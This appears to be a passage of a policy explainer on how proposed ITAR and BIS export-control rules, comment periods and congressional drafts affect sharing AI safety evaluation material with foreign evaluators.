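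Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) describes a broad proposal that DDTC published on October 1. The proposal would remove some items, including certain launchers and radar altimeters, from four categories of the U.S. Munitions List. It would also create an exemption for sending foreign-made military equipment back for repair. The four categories do not include Category XIV, which covers modified biological agents.

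One part of the proposal could help with test reports. Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* describes a clearer exclusion for unclassified descriptions of what an item does, provided they don't explain how it does it. A reviewer might rely on this to tell a foreign colleague the purpose of a model's proposed design without sharing the design. The gain would be small because the exclusion already exists in a less detailed form.

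DDTC also asked for examples of technical data that are in normal commercial use, or so widely available abroad that they no longer give the United States a critical military advantage. A method for making a biological weapon more harmful would not normally be in commercial use, and a developer would hesitate to argue publicly that it was that widely available abroad. The comment period closed on November 30.

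Congress does not appear to have passed any law on export licenses for AI safety tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Hyperdimensional describes as close to its own plan for private auditors. Members of Congress also began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Neither step would let a foreign evaluator read controlled material. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

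Since a recent executive order, BIS has used "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so a search for newer guidance that uses only "AI evaluation" could miss a relevant notice. Comments on the November rule are due by January 18, 2027. Developers could use them to describe their problems with safety testing, but BIS would not have to act on those comments because the rule is about chips.
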